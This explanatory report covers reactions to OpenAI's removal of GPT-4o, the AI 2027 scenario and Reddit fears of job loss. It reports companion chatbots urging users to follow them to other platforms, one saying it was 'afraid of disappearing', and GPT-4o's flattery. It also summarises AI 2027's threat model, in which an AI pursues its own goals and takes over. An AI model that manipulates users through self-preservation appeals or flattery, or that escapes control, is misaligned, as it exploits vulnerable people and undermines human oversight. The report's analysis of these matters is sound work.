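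Not everyone on the companion forums disliked the new model. One person who answered the Toronto team's survey welcomed a companion who was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic."

### What the protesters had lost

Lai examines motives most closely, though her data come from X, not Reddit. She and a second coder read 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so a few prolific users could have influenced the percentages.

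About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend, partner or source of comfort, and 13% described relying on it for work. About 6% did both. Nearly three-fifths of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories. Some of the attached users believed that their companion could not exist on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. The people who relied on GPT-4o for work had spent a lot of time learning to prompt it and building routines around its answers. One called it a partner in their creative business and its removal a huge blow.

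In a smaller sample of 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found attachment in 38% of the English posts and 78% of the Japanese ones. The gap between his English figure and Lai's 27% shows how much such percentages depend on the search terms, the days covered and the definition of attachment. Neither figure estimates how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o, because people content with GPT-5 had little reason to post about the old model.

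The Delft team found a similar mixture on Reddit. After the launch, posts about removed features and forced upgrades increased, and some described losing a familiar companion. Posts about declining performance and inconsistent behaviour also increased, with people complaining that their writing and coding routines had broken.

### Harm, dependence or lost choice

Researchers disagree about what the grief means. One view is that OpenAI hurt people by abruptly ending a relationship. Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that users can become attached to a companion much as they do to a person, and that losing it causes separation distress. He cites a study he led that compared Reddit posts about GPT-5 with posts by users of the companion app Replika, which removed erotic roleplay in 2023. Both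 changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, showed more signs of poor mental health and more often wrote that the companion's personality was entirely gone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for its return.

The difference makes sense if attachment drives the distress. In surveys for the same research, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. The people on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI are therefore unusual among ChatGPT users. People in AI romances also had trouble with companies altering their companions before GPT-5. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined 3,383 Reddit posts that people in AI romances wrote between 2017 and 12 August 2025,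 and found that discussion shifted from intimacy towards platform rules, technical faults and real-world consequences.

Others see the grief as a symptom of unhealthy dependence. The 13-hour shift is one example, and another member of the forum reported panic at the thought of losing a companion. Some people told Lee and colleagues that the companions themselves had urged them to move to another platform, and one companion said it was "afraid of disappearing." De Freitas argues that such appeals work because they make people feel responsible for the chatbot as well as comforted by it, so leaving feels like abandoning someone in need. Naito concludes that this attachment matters for safety, because once many users are attached to a model, a company will find it hard to change or withdraw it, even for good reasons.

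Grief alone doesn't prove dependence, since people also grieve for pets. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, but less than a pet. A better test is whether the companion takes the place of other people. Few of the posts in the MIT sample described effects on human relationships: 3.1% reported improvement, 2.0% damage and 4.0% neutral or mixed effects. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same people over time instead of sampling popular posts.

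The protest can also be read as a consumer complaint, because the company replaced a product that paying customers had chosen and didn't ask them first. Lai found some support for this reading. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%), but hardly more likely to express grief or betrayal. About half of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", mentioned rights. Part of this link is nearly automatic, however, because the phrases counted as references to rights included some about choice and consent.

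The tone on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI kept worsening through the autumn, even though paying users had GPT-4o back, which suggests that lost choice was not their only complaint. However, some members said the restored model was stricter and would go no further than a kiss, so they may have felt that they never got the old one back. One person could have been dependent on GPT-4o, hurt by its abrupt removal and angry at having no say, but these three explanations suggest different remedies. Advance notice and a period with both models available would address the abruptness and the loss of choice, but would not reduce dependence.

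### Was GPT-5 really less empathetic?

Keeman and Keeman tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, covering situations such as grief, suicidal thoughts and a romantic advance to the chatbot, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

Empathy averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The most serious safety finding came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

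This is useful evidence about crises, but it doesn't show that people who mourned GPT-4o imagined the change. The test used GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August. The researchers also instructed every model to be warm, which could have hidden differences in how they usually respond, and the scripted users had no months of shared history with a model. A product of Michael Keeman's own company scored the responses, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. People who said they missed GPT-4o's empathy may have been missing its humour, spontaneity or flattery, none of which the test scored.

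### Whether Reddit reversed itself

In April, Reddit users mocked GPT-4o for flattering them after an update that OpenAI undid within days. In August, they demanded the model's return after OpenAI removed it altogether, including the versions they had liked. Someone could consistently have wanted OpenAI to undo the update and keep GPT-4o.

The people posting in August were probably also different from those posting in April. Some users had enjoyed the effusive personality in April, as OpenAI's Joanne Jang acknowledged at the time, but had little reason to post about it until they lost it. Those who had found it cloying had little reason to protest its removal in August. Because votes bring the strongest current grievance to the top, the front page of r/ChatGPT could switch from complaints about the personality to complaints about its removal without anyone changing their mind.

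The Delft figures show that the August backlash was much larger than the one over flattery. The reaction to GPT-5 raised the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models by 10.3 points. That share fell by 2.5 points in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, a period that included the flattery episode. The flattery dispute lasted a few days, so it may not show up in an average over several weeks.

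Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared shares of posts and did not follow accounts, so it is still unknown how many individuals changed their minds. Reddit posts show usernames, so researchers could look for accounts that wrote about GPT-4o in both months and compare each account's posts. This method would miss some people who used throwaway accounts, and it could not show whether people who posted only once had changed their minds.

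## Reactions to the AI 2027 scenario and fears of losing work to AI

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a story about future AI systems, published on 3 April. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who later surveyed his readers about AI psychosis, helped with the writing. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. In March 2027 its AI becomes better at programming than the best humans, which speeds up work on the next version. AI passes human ability in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, while China steals the leading model and both countries cut corners on safety. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest system is pursuing its own goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum*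 (2025) summarises the choice its leaders face as either shutting the system down and losing the race to China, or continuing and risking loss of control. In the "race" ending they continue, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending humans keep control, but a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power. In both endings, AI automates most of the economy by about 2029 over public objections, and most jobs disappear quickly.

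Not everyone who worked on AI 2027 expected events to move this fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid acceleration had already moved to 2028, and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year. The most likely year can come before the median because many unlikely events could each cause a delay. For example, if a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have an independent 30% chance of happening, a scenario that follows the most likely path at every step leaves out all three, even though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

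### The "sloth with an abacus"

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project. No study appears to have measured how Reddit users reacted to the scenario. The Delft study of product forums left out r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/ControlProblem, where the scenario was most on topic, and r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of Alexander's blogs. Even a careful count of comments in these four forums would partly reflect who uses them. For example, r/singularity already attracted people who expected such a future.

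The best-documented response from a Reddit user is a technical analysis by Mambo-12345, who posted on the forum LessWrong as Peter Johnson. He examined the computer model behind the scenario's dates. The model starts from AI's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It then estimates when the horizon will be long enough for AI to outdo the best human programmers. Johnson found that in much of the model the starting point hardly mattered, and even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach advanced AI within a few years.

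The cause was an assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. However many doublings you add, the total never exceeds 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. The table compares this rule with steady doubling for an AI that has to reach tasks of about 1,000 hours.

| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
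|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 3.4 seconds | 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 3.4 milliseconds | 30 | 120 months | 38 months |

An AI that starts a million times further back arrives almost seven years later under steady doubling, but one year later under the shrinking rule. The model applied the shrinking rule in a little under half of its simulations, so it gave a large chance of arrival within a few years almost regardless of what AI could do at the start. The other simulations depended more on the starting point, and one defender of the model noted that the median date in Johnson's tests still ranged from 2027 to 2035.

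The AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented the rule in a "quick-and-dirty way" that didn't work for arbitrary starting points, and that it should have made clearer how heavily the rule influenced the results. It defended the rule itself as a real possibility that fitted recent trends. It argued that a sloth with an abacus would not be on an accelerating trend. It also said that its views rested more on a second forecast, which this problem affected much less. That forecast estimated the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work.

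The defence is partly reasonable, because a rule that is wrong for a sloth could still be right for the AI of 2025. But if the rule largely determines the date, then the date is only as reliable as the evidence for acceleration, and readers who thought the model measured how far AI had left to go were misreading it.

The blogger Steve Newman raised a separate objection about what would happen after AI began to automate research. AI 2027 estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years at the ordinary human pace, and that AI would compress this into about a year. Newman pointed out that this would require nearly every part of the work to speed up. If even a tenth of it could not, that tenth alone would take ten years. In a reply that the authors endorsed, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that an AI better than the best human researchers at everything leaves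 no task that has to wait for a person. He accepted that the computing power needed for experiments could still be a bottleneck, which is where the two sides really disagree.

### How the dates moved

The AI 2027 group's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's medians had shifted towards 2030 by early 2026. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the group predicted that, on the current path, an AI researcher as capable as an AI company's own staff would arrive sometime in 2027. That is close to the scenario's original schedule.

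*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described many other forecasters reconsidering their dates after a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the most alarming prediction, that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also devoted a section to the many sceptics.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the doubling time of AI's time horizon at about 3.6 months. METR defines the horizon as the length of task that AI completes half the time, which is a lower bar than the scenario's model sets. That horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Under the rules in the table, one hour in March 2025 would have become 32 hours after 20 months of steady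 doubling, or about 96 hours if each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last. The measured figure is nearer the first. The comparison is rough because the success rates differ, METR changed its tasks and AI companies have stronger models that they haven't released. The longer record supports the authors' expectation that doublings would speed up, since METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. After another year the two rules would give 256 hours and nearly 40,000, so it should soon be easier to tell which fits better.

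### Stories of lost work

Scenarios like this one have a limited audience, in wennerberg's view. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, wennerberg asked why people campaigning about extinction had so little in common with people campaigning against data centres, and the audience laughed. One audience's reaction is weak evidence, but job loss is certainly easier than extinction to talk about from experience.

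In 2025 someone on r/AskReddit, a general forum with 35 million members, asked people who had lost their jobs to AI what had happened. In one of the most popular replies, a data scientist with 13 years' experience described recommending a method for grouping sensor readings, but the boss preferred one suggested by Microsoft's Copilot. A few weeks later the company laid off the whole data team. A graphic designer still had a job but now spent it correcting AI's output, and felt that "my job description was rewritten overnight." Other commenters doubted that AI was to blame. One called it "just an excuse to cut staff", and another expected that companies would mostly hire fewer people rather than fire existing staff.

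*Algorithmic anxiety* (2026), a University of Johannesburg study, analysed 1,454 comments from this thread with two sentiment tools, which gave nearly opposite results. VADER rated 52% of the comments positive and 33% negative. The other tool, which the study calls BERT, rated 12% positive and 51% negative.

VADER, like the Toronto team's method for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, relies mainly on a dictionary of scored words. An invented example is the comment "Wonderful, the chatbot is so good at my job that I'm free every weekday." If the dictionary gives "wonderful" 3 points, "good" 2, "free" 2 and every other word none, the total is 7 and the comment counts as strongly positive. BERT, a neural network trained on labelled tweets, takes account of how the words in a comment relate to each other, so it has a better chance of detecting that the writer is out of work and being sarcastic.

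The researchers read comments on which the tools disagreed, found a lot of sarcasm and resignation, and trusted BERT more. They were probably right to do so, although some of their numbers are inconsistent. They report 659 comments that VADER rated positive and BERT rated negative. This would leave only 84 other comments for BERT to rate negative, although VADER rated more than 470 negative. The tools would then agree less often than expected by chance, yet the study reports agreement somewhat above chance. In any case, neither percentage measures what workers in general think about AI, because the question invited replies from people AI had hurt.

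The commenters were angry mostly at executives and consultants, and much less at the technology. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (Collins, 2026) found similar complaints in 8,263 posts and comments about AI from June 2024 to March 2025 on r/antiwork, a forum for critics of modern work. People there feared being replaced, but they also complained about fixing AI's mistakes, software that screened their job applications, and profits their employers didn't share. A few hoped AI would give them more free time. Collins grouped the posts by pairs of words that often appeared together and did not publish what share of them made each complaint. The method also included some irrelevant posts, since the first of the ten largest groups was almost entirely about the deaths of Boeing whistleblowers.

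### Worry about one's own career

Forums that aren't about losing work to AI better show how much people discuss it. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted about 253,000 posts and comments on AI from 26 education forums, dated November 2022 to April 2026. Worry about one's own career and finances made up 10.2% of the discussion, the replacement of whole professions across society 0.9%, and cheating and its detection 37%. Posts on personal worries drew 21 comments each, compared with 8 for posts on the replacement of professions.

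The exact split between the two kinds of worry is uncertain, because two people who sorted a sample by hand chose the same topic for only 43% of the posts. But mislabelling would have to be very lopsided to produce an elevenfold gap by itself. Yüce and colleagues advise relying on broader groups of topics. Career worries of all kinds, including choice of degree, made up 15.7%. People on these forums want advice on what to study and whether to stay in a profession, and a post about the fate of all professions gives them little to respond to.

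Career worry was most prominent in r/nursing and r/medicalschool, where it made up almost a third of the discussion of AI. Many of the popular posts there were jokes. One nurse doubted that a department that couldn't replace a nine-year-old computer would buy AI. Commenters worried more that AI would take the easy cases and leave fewer staff to deal with the stressful ones. Across all the forums, career worry's share of the discussion peaked at 11.4% in the third quarter of 2023 rather than growing steadily as AI improved.

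Studies of posts from before 2025 found people adapting to AI as well as worrying about it. *AI as a threat?* (2025) examined forums for 72 occupations, from actuaries to firefighters, with data from 2009 to 2024. Many people feared being replaced, but a growing number used AI in their work, and those whose jobs relied on mathematics and problem-solving worried less. The Princeton project *ECHO*, by Rao, Zhou and colleagues, collected 3,137 personal stories about AI and work from 20 forums between December 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 1,425 were about losing work, 568 about changing career and 1,144 about using AI to work better. The mix varied greatly by occupation, with lost work making up 63% of the stories from writers, artists and other creative workers but only 14% of those from teachers.

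### What polls and payrolls show

Fear of job losses was also widespread outside Reddit. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of US adults said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Fewer people expected AI to hurt their own prospects, with 32% of US workers in a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025 thinking it would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run.

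Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about society-wide job loss, but the topic hardly comes up on the education forums. Both findings can be true because people agree that something is a concern much more readily than they raise it unprompted. The AI Futures Project relied on this difference when it predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, even in a world with autonomous AI hackers.

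*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares interviews about AI and the economy, which a chatbot conducted with 1,058 US adults in August 2025, to unprompted Reddit posts from 2023 and 2024. The government's role accounted for 26% of the relevant passages in the interviews, where the chatbot had been told to ask about it, and 1.3% of those from Reddit. The two sources were much closer in the range of worries they covered. Of 22 themes taken from polls and other published reports, the researchers found 16 on Reddit and 16 in the interviews. Reddit thus seems a fairly good guide to which worries people have.

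The strongest evidence that AI has taken jobs concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The economists compared workers within the same firm, which ruled out troubles that affected a whole company equally. They could not fully rule out causes that hit junior programmers in particular, such as the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom.

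Broader studies found little evidence that AI had affected jobs or pay. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of 11 occupations exposed to AI. In March 2026 Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but it found tentative signs that hiring of young people into their occupations had slowed.

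These results conflict less than they seem to, because workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force. They could have a much harder time finding work without visibly changing the national figures. Slower hiring, which the commenter on r/AskReddit expected, also barely shows up in unemployment figures or in the pay of people who already have jobs. This evidence supports the fears of students and new graduates more than it supports fear of mass layoffs, though the Danish data end in 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since.

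*Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (Farooqi, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 28 computer science students at the University of Toronto and interviews with 25. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strong agreement, the students averaged 4.5 on whether AI made them anxious about their careers, and 3.2 on whether they had considered leaving their field or had ever left one because of AI. Many were learning more about AI instead. The sample is tiny. The flyers mentioned job anxiety and so probably attracted anxious students, which makes it more notable that the answers were mild.

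People who have yet to choose a degree can avoid the field more easily. In autumn 2026 undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at US institutions fell by more than 12%, according to National Student Clearinghouse data, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. Business Standard reported the figures under a headline saying that enrolment was falling "as AI takes jobs", but enrolment counts don't record students' reasons. The technology industry had been hiring fewer graduates since 2022 because of higher interest rates and AI, among other reasons. Graduate programmes, which depend more on international students and are therefore more exposed to changes in visa policy, lost 27% of their students over two years, compared with 18% for undergraduate programmes. AI probably put off some applicants, but they may have been reacting to headlines and Reddit threads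 about lost jobs, whether or not those were accurate.
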